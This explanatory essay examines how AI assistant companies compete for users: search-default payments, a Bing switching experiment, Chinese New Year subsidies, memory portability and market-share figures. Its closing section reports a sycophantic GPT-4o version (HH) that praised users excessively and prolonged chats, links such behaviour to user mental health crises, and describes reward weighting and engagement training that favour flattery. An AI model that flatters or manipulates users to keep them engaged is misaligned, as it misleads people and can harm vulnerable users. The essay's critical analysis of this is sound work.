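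In December 2024, Apple began letting Siri pass questions it couldn't handle to ChatGPT, and reportedly neither Apple nor OpenAI paid the other. OpenAI got a place on the iPhone, and Apple got better answers to those questions. An AI company can therefore get a valuable placement for free if the device maker needs its product.

### Google's payments for search defaults

Google has made similar deals for two decades. It pays browser and phone makers about $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

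In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through these contracts. The US government wanted Mehta to ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused both in September 2025. He worried a ban would badly hurt companies that depended on the money, such as the maker of the Firefox browser. He also thought AI companies had become serious competitors to Google and had the money to challenge it.

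Mehta did put limits on the contracts, and he applied them to the Gemini app as well as to search:

- Google may still pay for preinstallation and default placement.
- It may not pay a company to carry Gemini exclusively or stop it from offering a rival assistant.
- It may not make access to its app store depend on installing Gemini.
- Its default contracts may last no more than a year, a limit that Mehta set in the final judgment that December.

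Google must also share some of its search data with competitors, which can include AI companies. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government did in February. Google asked the court to suspend the data-sharing orders during the appeals, but not the limits on contracts.

Under these rules, a rival can try to outbid Google for a place on a phone every year, which makes it harder for Google to turn one large payment into a lasting advantage. But Google can also keep winning the auction, and it has more money than nearly any potential bidder. Even a phone maker that can install three assistants will still set the power button to open only one of them.

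### What happens when people are paid to switch

Google has long argued that it is popular because it is good, and that anyone who disagrees can easily switch. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first published in January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested this with an experiment on American computer users in spring 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used over two months. The main results cover 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google at the start, while the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

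Allcott and colleagues randomly divided the Google users into four groups. A control group saw instructions for changing their bookmarks, and their choice of search engine did not change. The other three groups tested different ways of moving people to Bing:

| What the researchers did with Google users | How many moved to Bing | How many of those stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% | Not measured separately |
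| Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 81% | 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks, 46% after two months |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 58% | 33% |

Simply asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Of the 149 Google users who were asked, 1.2% left, which is about two people. If the effort of changing a setting had been the main thing keeping people on Google, many more should have left once someone walked them through it. Among Bing users who were asked the same question, 14% switched to Google, but that is only four or five people out of 32.

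Two weeks of using Bing had a much larger effect. A third of the people who had taken the money chose to keep Bing when they were free to go back. They had faced the same question as the first group, and the main difference was that they now knew what Bing was like. Their rating of its quality had risen by 0.6 standard deviations, which is a fairly large change. In a later survey of people who had kept it, 66% reported that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% that they had got used to it. (They could give more than one reason.)

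A default can last well after the payments stop. People in the two-day group had done everything they were paid for by the third day, and 46% of them were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

After two weeks, 60% of the people who had accepted the two-day paid offer were still using Bing, compared with 33% of those who had accepted the two-week paid offer and then had to choose whether to keep it. The groups aren't identical, since more people accepted the shorter offer, but the gap suggests that many people stay with a product only because nobody asks them to choose.

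### The price of a lasting user

The experiment also gives a rough price for users who stay. If $10 buys a two-week trial and one person in three keeps the product, each lasting user costs about $30. With the two-day offer, each person still using Bing after two months cost about $22, but fewer of them had deliberately chosen it.

Some Google users were much cheaper to move than others. Allcott and colleagues also offered smaller groups $1 or $25 for the two weeks. Bing's share rose to 31% with $1, 64% with $10 and 74% with $25. (The 64% is Bing's market share, so it differs slightly from the 58% who switched for the money.) In a group of 100 people, raising the payment from $1 to $10 would win about 33 more users for an extra $609, or around $18 each. Raising it from $10 to $25 would win only ten more, at about $121 each, mostly because the company must also pay the higher amount to everyone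 who would have accepted less.

A company may be able to get a third of its rival's users to try its product for very little money. Winning nearly all of them would be extremely expensive, because some people strongly prefer the product they already use.

Changes in Bing's quality had no clear effect on whether people kept using it, at least over a few weeks. For half of the Google users who were offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, putting the most relevant ones at the bottom. These users rated Bing's results as worse, but Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as nine points. Removing most of Bing's ads also had no clear effect.

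This is some evidence against the view that people abandon products that serve them badly, but it doesn't refute that view. Reversed search results are irritating rather than harmful, and people can still find what they want by scrolling down. They may react more strongly to an assistant that gives them bad advice, if they find out that the advice was bad.

### What a trial can and can't do

Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of the American market for search on computers. In the model, the effort of switching plays almost no role, but an estimated 34% of people never pay attention to which search engine they use. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterwards. That 21-cent difference is tiny, but it matters because so many people are nearly indifferent between Bing and Google.

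The model predicts that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone knew how good Bing and Google were, paid attention and could switch without effort. Google would still have most of the market, so people mostly use it because they prefer it, but some of its lead comes from people who have never tried anything else.

They then used the model to compare remedies. A screen that asks Chrome users to pick a search engine when they install the browser, as the European Union requires, would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points but leave people worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google wouldn't get around to switching back. A better option would be to make Bing the default and ask people to choose after they have used it for a while. This would cut Google's share by 15 points and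 leave people about as well off as before.

This evidence suggests that a default is valuable partly because it stops people from learning about the alternatives. Because Google pays to be the default, many people don't try Bing and find out that they might like it. A subsidized trial instead gives people experience with a product, which can help a newcomer overcome a poor reputation or the lack of one.

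The results probably apply only partly to AI assistants. Search engines are similar enough that many people barely care which one they use, and Google can find a plumber with little information about the user. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may be harder to leave, and trying a rival may be less persuasive. The experiment also left out phones. Its participants regularly took paid surveys online and were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so they may have cared more about $10 and found it easier to change a setting.

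The trial also required people to do at least 90% of their searches on Bing to get the money, so they learned what Bing was like. Commercial giveaways usually have no such condition, and someone who downloads an assistant to claim a voucher may use it only once.

### China's Lunar New Year giveaways

In February 2026, China's largest technology companies in effect ran a test of this on hundreds of millions of people. Giving money in red envelopes is a Lunar New Year tradition, and companies have long sent digital ones to attract users. This time they used them to promote AI assistants.

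| Company and assistant | What it gave away | What happened during the giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan (about $435 million) | 73.5 million daily users on February 7 |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) | More than 3.6 billion lucky draws |
| Baidu, Ernie | 500 million yuan (about $72 million) | Monthly users quadrupled by February 10 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 100,000 prizes, and cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan | 78.7 million daily users on February 7 and 1.9 billion interactions on New Year's Eve |

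Most of these figures come from Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). ByteDance's prizes included humanoid robots and electric cars, according to The Information.

Alibaba's campaign had the largest effect. Qwen had about 7 million daily users just before the campaign began on February 6, according to the data firm QuestMobile, so the number grew about tenfold in two days. Alibaba gave each person a 25-yuan ($3.60) voucher to spend by asking Qwen to order something. More than 130 million people had used Qwen's shopping features by February 17. If Alibaba spent its whole budget on these people, it paid about 23 yuan for each, close to the value of one voucher.

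The voucher was sensibly designed because people had to use the assistant to buy something, so they learned what it could do, as the participants in the Bing trial did. It also brought in people who had been slow to try AI, and nearly half of the orders came from county-level towns. But ordering free noodles through Qwen doesn't teach people whether they want its help to order noodles at full price.

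A fair measure of retention would be how many people who first came to Qwen for a voucher were still using it some weeks after the last voucher had expired. Daily users on the second day of a giveaway are counted too early to show this, and Baidu's monthly figure includes anyone who opened the app once. Alibaba made retention harder to judge by announcing on February 17 that it would extend its promotions.

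The cost of each lasting user depends almost entirely on the share of people who stay. At 23 yuan (about $3.30) per person, each lasting user would cost $11 if 30% stayed, $33 if 10% stayed and $165 if 2% stayed.

Two earlier New Year campaigns had very different results. In 2014, Tencent let people send each other red envelopes of money through its messaging app, WeChat. Recipients had to link a bank card to withdraw the money, which also let them pay for other things. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose payment service had dominated the market, compared the campaign to the attack on Pearl Harbor. WeChat's payment service became one of the two that nearly everyone in China uses.

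In 2019, Baidu gave away 900 million yuan around the New Year television gala, and its search app's daily users reportedly rose from about 160 million to 300 million. By one widely repeated estimate, only 2% of the new users still used the app a week later. That estimate may be too low, but nobody disputes that most of the new users soon left.

The difference is probably what users had when the subsidies ended. WeChat's users had a linked card and friends they could send money to, so the subsidy started a network effect, while Baidu's users had some cash and another search app. An assistant that holds someone's address, payment details and order history is somewhere in between, because it is easier to use the second time but doesn't become more useful when a friend has it too.

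Giveaways can attract users very quickly, but they still depend on the companies and officials who control how people get to the product. WeChat blocked links to Qwen's vouchers. It had already blocked links from Tencent's own Yuanbao for pestering people to share them. On February 14, China's market regulator summoned seven large internet companies and warned them against "excessive competition".

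On February 7, ByteDance's Doubao had more daily users than Qwen, even though Doubao's main giveaway was still more than a week away. Alibaba's 3 billion yuan brought Qwen almost level with a rival that had built its audience over a longer time and whose owner also ran Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

### Spending that bought little

Microsoft used its wealth and its control of Windows to promote its Copilot assistant. It preinstalled Copilot on Windows computers and, in January 2024, announced a Copilot key, the first big change to the Windows keyboard in almost 30 years. The following month, it ran a one-minute Super Bowl ad for Copilot, when 30 seconds cost around $7 million.

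Yet a year later, the consumer version of Copilot had only about 20 million weekly users, according to the newsletter *Newcomer*, which reported figures that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, showed the company's executives in March 2025. That number had hardly changed in months, while ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users.

Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so a worse model doesn't explain this. ChatGPT had appeared first and had become the name people knew. Many people may also have preferred ChatGPT or been confused by Microsoft's use of the Copilot name for several products. Preinstallation put Copilot in front of people who already had another assistant and saw no reason to switch. Microsoft's placement was more like the search engine choice screen than the two-week trial, because people could ignore the Copilot key forever.

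An assistant can also gain users quickly with almost no advertising. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its assistant this way in January 2025. Within days, it was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, because people had heard that it was nearly as good as ChatGPT and had cost far less to build. In China, it overtook Doubao, which ByteDance had been promoting heavily. DeepSeek's rival Moonshot, which had reportedly spent hundreds of millions of yuan advertising its Kimi assistant in 2024, soon cut its marketing and concentrated on its models.

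DeepSeek didn't keep its lead either, and it lost users it had spent almost nothing to acquire. Its app changed little over the following months, while ByteDance kept promoting Doubao and adding features such as voice calls and image editing. By the autumn of 2025, Doubao again had more monthly users in China than DeepSeek.

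## How firmly are people tied to one AI assistant?

Someone who leaves ChatGPT can take the same questions to Gemini that evening. They may lose whatever ChatGPT has learned about them and the ease of using something familiar, but they don't lose touch with the people who stay, as someone who leaves Facebook does.

Several of the ties between people and assistants discourage existing users from leaving but give newcomers no reason to join, so these ties alone can't lock in a standard.

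| Tie | On a social network | With an assistant | Does it attract newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people on the service | Strong | Weak, except in shared workspaces | Yes |
| Learning from all users | Strong for video feeds | Modest, since rivals can catch up | Yes |
| Memory and personalization | Moderate | Moderate, and getting easier to move | No |
| Connected apps | Weak | Weak at home, often strong at work | Not much |
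| Habit | Strong | Strong for daily users | No |
| Emotional attachment | Mostly to other people | Strong for some users | No |

(The ratings are rough judgments.)

### Other people

Most people use an assistant alone. Its advice on a tax form doesn't get better when a friend uses it too, and anyone can paste that advice into a message to someone who uses a different assistant. By contrast, many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment stayed on TikTok mainly because their classmates did.

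Companies have tried to make assistants more social. OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, so friends can plan a trip together with the assistant. But those friends almost certainly have another app for talking to each other, and they can use a different assistant for the next trip.

Shared projects at work tie people to an assistant more firmly. If eight colleagues keep a project's files, instructions and past conversations in one assistant, one of them who prefers a different assistant can't easily switch alone. But this gives people at other companies no reason to choose the same assistant.

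### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

An assistant can also improve because people use it. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways this happens.

With across-user learning, a company uses everyone's data to improve the product for everyone. Google Maps predicts traffic better when more drivers use it, and a driver who installs it today gets the same predictions as one who has had it for years. With within-user learning, the company uses one person's data to improve the product for that person. A Nest thermostat learns when its owner likes the heating on, but this doesn't improve other people's thermostats.

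In both cases,

value to a user = value of the basic product + value added by learning.

Suppose assistants A and B are each worth 10 on their own, and learning has added 3 to A. B's maker then releases a better model, which raises B's value to 12.

If A's maker learned across users, A is worth 13 to everyone, so old users and newcomers both prefer it to B. This is an advantage in quality rather than a switching cost, because an old user who moves to B gives up only what a newcomer who chose B would. The old user can also return to A at any time and get the full 13.

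If A's maker learned within users, A is worth 13 to an old user but 10 to a newcomer, so old users stay and newcomers choose B. The extra 3 is a switching cost because an old user who moved would have to teach B the same things. It grows the longer someone uses A, but it doesn't help A's maker win new users.

The two kinds of learning together can create a network effect, even when the product is free and people can switch at any time. Newcomers who expect an assistant to adapt to them also expect leaving to become harder. They therefore have a reason to choose the assistant they expect to be best in a few years, which may be the one most other people choose now. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this.

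Hagiu and Wright's results are fairly reassuring about subsidies. In their basic models, which have only one kind of learning, companies may sell below cost to gain data, but the product that is best for society still wins. A worse product can win if both kinds of learning are present and people expect it to win. Hagiu and Wright also warn that forcing a leading company to share its data can backfire, because companies that expect to share have less reason to subsidize users.

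Assistants benefit from some across-user learning, since companies can train them on users' ratings. But Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* why people often overstate such advantages. A company may soon learn most of what there is to learn from its data, and rivals can copy any improvement they can see. Rivals can see how an assistant behaves by talking to it, whereas TikTok's record of what people watch is much harder to replace. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) gives the example of speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets removed most of the value of unique customer data.

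The early market for assistants also suggests that a company can do without a huge audience. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues used Sensor Tower data on seven assistants' mobile apps. In December 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 150 times as many daily users as Claude, yet Claude brought in about three times as much revenue per user. This shows that Anthropic could make a product people would pay for without having many users. It doesn't show that user data is worthless, because Anthropic had other sources of data, including business customers.

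### Can people take their memories with them?

Memory is the tie that most resembles Hagiu and Wright's within-user learning. A workshop paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that lasting advantage in digital services increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, and less from network size alone.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much it helps to know a user's tastes. They used about 128,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. From these votes, they modeled what different people like, such as accuracy, length or tables. They then predicted how often people would prefer a chosen answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample.

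Predictions of which of ten models' answers was best were right 54% of the time when they used only the question, barely better than a coin flip, and 65% of the time when they also used the person's tastes. So knowing the user is valuable, but a company may be able to learn enough quickly. In a simulation, 40 choices between pairs of answers closed 58% of the gap in value between the two methods.

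The benefit also seems easy to move to another assistant. On a smaller set of 100 questions, Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of the user's tastes. People would have preferred the result 68% of the time, which is about as good as choosing among ten models. A user could paste the same description into a rival's assistant. In the example of A and B, someone who carried over 2 of the 3 points of learning would find B worth 14 and have a reason to leave A.

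This research covers tastes in answers, though, not knowledge of someone's job, children or half-finished novel. Some users' preference for links accounted for 42% of the gain from the instruction. People also have to know their own tastes, or get their old assistant to describe them, before they can take those tastes to a new assistant.

Several companies now offer tools for moving a user's information from one AI assistant to another. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which replies with a summary of the information it has about the user. The user then pastes that summary into Claude's memory settings. Anthropic advertises that this takes less than a minute.

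Google introduced a similar tool in March 2026. In *Make the switch*, Gemini product manager Sanglaji acknowledged that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, people can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue old conversations in Gemini. The tool excluded work and school accounts, and in April it wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google was still promoting it in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

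Switching between two assistants can take more work in one direction than the other. 蘇 (2026) tested moves between Claude and ChatGPT in September 2026 for *換AI不用重教一次！*, a guide in the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*. Memories, preferences and skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) could be moved in both directions, but full conversations could not be moved in either. Importing memories into Claude took two steps, while moving to ChatGPT took six, including finding a download link inside a file and asking Claude to summarize the conversations. An import tool is a cheap way to win a rival's users, so the market leader has the least reason to make a good one.

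People may also hesitate to give a new company everything they told the old one. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, that flags sensitive conversations so people can leave them behind. Using the tool currently requires installing the programming language Python and reviewing conversations one by one, which few people will do.

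In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion signed an open letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026), promising to support common standards that let people reuse their documents, instructions and skills with any assistant. But the letter makes an exception for conversation histories, memories and personalization, which people may reasonably expect a platform to keep private. The privacy concerns are real, but the exception also benefits OpenAI, and it covers what an ordinary user would probably miss most after switching. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) raises the concern that companies will return to trapping people with their own data because it is profitable.

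### Connected apps, habit and attachment

An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and files can do more for them, but for an individual, reconnecting these to a new assistant mostly means signing in again. With common standards such as MCP, which lets assistants use outside software, developers can build one connection for many assistants. Google is unusual because it also owns the email service and the phone's operating system, so a person may stay with Gemini because they are tied to Gmail or Android.

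Businesses have more to redo when they switch assistants. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that companies that have already tested a model within their own systems will move more slowly than independent developers. Their employees may have no choice about switching. According to 蘇's guide, only the primary owner of a Claude team or enterprise account can export conversations, so ordinary members can't export even their own.

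Habit can keep people with a product even when a rival is easy to learn. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* notes that there isn't much of a learning curve. But many of those who were paid to try Bing stayed with it because they never thought about leaving, and the same can happen with other products. In December 2025, about 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly mobile users opened the app on a given day, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. These ratios partly reflect how useful people find each assistant, but they also suggest that ChatGPT was a daily routine for a much larger share of its users.

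Emotional attachment can be the strongest tie for the people who feel it, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. It also depends most directly on how an assistant behaves. Someone can transfer a memory file that includes details of their divorce, but the new assistant still won't respond in the voice they are used to. However, the attachment may be to one version of a model, which the company can replace whether or not the user agrees. Someone who uses ChatGPT for years may therefore stay tied to the company without keeping the behavior that first attracted them.

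### Do people use more than one assistant?

If people were very firmly tied to one AI assistant, they would rarely use a second or try a new one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked for signs of both behaviors on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps can use hundreds of models. The data covered three months in early 2025, when Anthropic and Google released important new models.

Developers adopted the new models within weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rival companies' models didn't obviously change. Use of two new Gemini models also grew quickly, without clearly taking users from the models Fradkin compared them with. Each of the four popular apps in the study, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, used a mix of models.

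Yet some demand was surprisingly persistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more than twice as much for input text and scored 60.4% on a coding test, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Limits on the early version of Gemini may explain part of this, and Fradkin suggests that developers may also have valued qualities the test didn't measure, or found that Claude worked better with their tools.

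These buyers can switch models unusually easily because OpenRouter is designed for it. The data doesn't include people using the ChatGPT app. It also shows that each app used several models, but not whether each person did. One programmer might always choose Claude while another in the same app always chooses Gemini.

Cohen and colleagues studied how ordinary consumers responded to 15 model launches between May 2023 and December 2025. They found that the market grew around every launch, with total daily users rising by an average of 13.7% in the following 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ChatGPT's user base grew as well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies were enlarging the market rather than taking users from each other.

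That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The market was growing fast anyway, and Cohen and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation. Fifteen rises of 13.7% would have made the market almost seven times as large, but it only about tripled. Unless the market shrank between launches, they must have counted some of the growth more than once, which they acknowledge can happen when launches are close together. ChatGPT's share also fell from 89% to about 79% over the study, though a company can lose share in a growing market without losing users.

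The totals seem to add up each app's users, so a person who uses two apps in a day counts twice. If a ChatGPT user starts using Claude as well, the market appears to grow and nobody appears to leave. This may be what happened in late February 2026, when millions of people turned to Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Daniel McCarthy, who worked on the study, said in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users stayed about flat immediately afterwards, while Anthropic's rose sharply. Either newcomers replaced the people who left ChatGPT, or many people added Claude and kept using ChatGPT.

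### How ChatGPT can have both 46% and 81% of the market

Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May 2026. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 81% of activity across six chatbots in September, and that no rival reached 10%. Both figures can be right, because Sensor Tower appears to count people while Graphite counts visits.

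Sensor Tower seems to base its market shares on monthly users. It estimated that Claude had about 245 million in May. If those users made up Claude's share of about 10.3%, ChatGPT's 46.4% would be about 1.1 billion users, which fits the figure of over a billion in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). Graphite, a marketing firm, instead used Similarweb's estimates of sessions, which count each time someone visits the website or opens the app.

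Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT 40 times a month, and 60 of them also open Gemini 10 times. ChatGPT then has 62.5% of the two apps' combined monthly user count (100 of 160) but 87% of their sessions (4,000 of 4,600). When people use more than one assistant, the market can therefore look much more evenly divided by users than by use.

The gap in actual use is large. Google reported more than a billion monthly Gemini users in August. If Gemini had less than 10% of September's 76 billion sessions, its users averaged fewer than eight sessions each that month. The true number could be higher, because Graphite may have missed people who use Gemini inside Google's other products.

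The newest comparison, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), also gives shares of chatbot website visits, which don't include mobile app use.

| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of mobile apps (Cohen and colleagues) | December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | About 0.5% |
| Users, probably monthly (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | About 10.3% |
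| Website and app sessions (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Website visits worldwide (Similarweb) | Fall 2026 | Below about 67% | About 25% | 11.7% |

The first two rows measure use differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT lost 32 percentage points in five months. ChatGPT's share is higher in daily figures because its users return so often. By Cohen and colleagues' ratios, Gemini had 16% as many daily mobile users as ChatGPT in December, but about 40% as many monthly users. Claude's share is also much higher on the web than in mobile apps, probably because people use it for work on a computer.

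Rivals have still gained share. Claude's share of website visits rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026. In the United States it reached 14.8%, close to Gemini's 16.5%. ChatGPT meanwhile kept gaining users, and its sessions began to rise again in July after changing little for a year.

### Who is tied, and to what?

Network effects are weak for most people who use an assistant on their own. Newcomers have little reason to choose the assistant that others use, except that they have heard of ChatGPT and may expect the most popular assistant to be the best. A company would therefore need an enormous lead before that lead alone decided what newcomers chose. If network effects were strong, Claude would have been unlikely to grow so rapidly from a very small base.

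Switching assistants is much harder for some people than for others. Someone who occasionally asks for a recipe could switch easily, while someone who has confided in an assistant for a year has more to lose, even if a tool can transfer the facts it has stored. The most firmly tied are probably people who are attached to a particular assistant and employees whose company has built its work around one. Shared projects create a network effect for those employees, but mainly within the company.

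A company that has paid for a lead is therefore more likely to keep it among existing users than to win the next generation of users. Its assistant's behavior may still spread, because people who use several assistants can compare them directly, and rivals have a reason to copy what those people like.

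## Does competing for users make assistants flatter them and hold them longer?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested several new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of its users. One version did especially well, but the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered people too much. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

### The version called HH

For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers made many candidates with slightly different training and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests that followed, users preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

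HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is in charge of tone, thought HH felt off. The model did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in exaggerated language.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team therefore had numbers from the A/B tests but none for what it had noticed. OpenAI later said that it had launched the update because the people who tried it seemed to like it, and that this was "the wrong call".

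HH reached all users by Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. When someone jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, GG, a process that took about a day.

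Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. According to OpenAI, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

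An A/B test compares averages, which is how HH could win one and then annoy so many people. Suppose people use an assistant four days a week on average. With a new version, 80 out of 100 people use it 4.2 days a week, while the other 20 dislike it and use it only 3.6 days. The average rises to 4.08, so the new version wins. Praise may also be pleasant for a few days and tiresome after a month, which a short test would miss.

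A small test is even worse at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 7 in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that number by half, a test on 10,000 people would find 10 or 11 cases instead of 7, which could easily be chance.

### From "healthy engagement" to Code Orange

Withdrawing HH didn't end the flattery, because GG was also sycophantic and stayed in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

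OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In August 2025, it wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, changed how it used feedback, and promised to better measure the assistant's long-term usefulness.

A count of daily users does not distinguish healthy engagement from unhealthy engagement. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes most users as having a neutral relationship with ChatGPT, but links heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. This is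 a correlation, and it may arise because lonely people talk to ChatGPT more. MIT Media Lab, which took part in the research, concluded that both the model's and the user's behavior can affect how people fare. Whatever the cause, some of the heavy users who add most to a company's engagement figures are doing badly.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that August, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

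Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, and said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Besides offering a choice of personalities, the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

In a "Code Orange" that month, Turley warned all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He also linked to the goal of increasing daily active users by 5%.

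This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers, under competitive pressure, saw a less validating assistant as a commercial problem. It isn't evidence that they decided to bring the flattery back, because a company can raise daily use by 5% in many ways, such as answering faster or adding features.

### How ratings change a model

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, so its behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose there are only two signals, one for the quality of an answer and one for how likely the user is to approve of it. If a user asks about a weak business plan, a frank answer might score 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one might score 6 and 9.

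| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Which answer training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 | Frank |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.75 | Frank |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once approval counts for more than a third of the total. If approval starts at 10% and engineers make a change that adds 15 points, it reaches 25% and the frank answer still scores higher. If another team makes a similar change for the same update, approval reaches about 40% and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened with HH, although its real signals are more complicated.

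A company could give users' approval less weight in training, but it has few good measures to replace it. It can learn within seconds whether someone liked an answer about their marriage, but may never learn whether the answer helped. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training therefore relies on immediate approval, and that retention goals reinforce this. They want AI companies to offer at least one widely available, optional mode that is trained and tested for users' long-term well-being.

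Subsidized users can make this problem worse because they also act as unpaid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies have to pay professional raters but get a thumbs-up from a user for free. A company that has spent billions to attract users has a huge supply of these ratings and a commercial reason to use them.

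### What an early companion app learned about retention

By 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and AI friends, was trying to train its chatbot directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The chatbot wrote several possible replies to each message, usually four. A second, smaller model then picked the one that people seemed most likely to find engaging, based on what users had done in millions of earlier conversations.

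Irvine and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a chatbot's reply. The first picked the reply most likely to keep the conversation going, the second picked the one least likely to make the user press the button for a different reply, and the third combined the two goals. They gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared these groups with one whose chatbot didn't filter replies in any of these ways.

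| What the filter looked for | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that keeps the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| A reply the user won't ask to replace | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that made conversations longest improved retention the least. People ask for a different reply when they don't like the one they got, so avoiding bad replies seems to have brought more people back than prolonging the chat did. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so part of the gap may be chance. They are also relative changes, so if 10% of users would have stayed without the filter, the best version would have kept about 13%.

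The experiment measured use but did not measure flattery, and people may have stayed because the replies were better. A filter for four-star replies, the highest rating, made conversations only about 1% longer, which could be chance. Filters that avoided the lowest ratings made them 9% or 10% longer. Chai's results therefore support the idea that a company can train a chatbot to keep its users, but not that it has to flatter them to do so.

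### Training on simulated users

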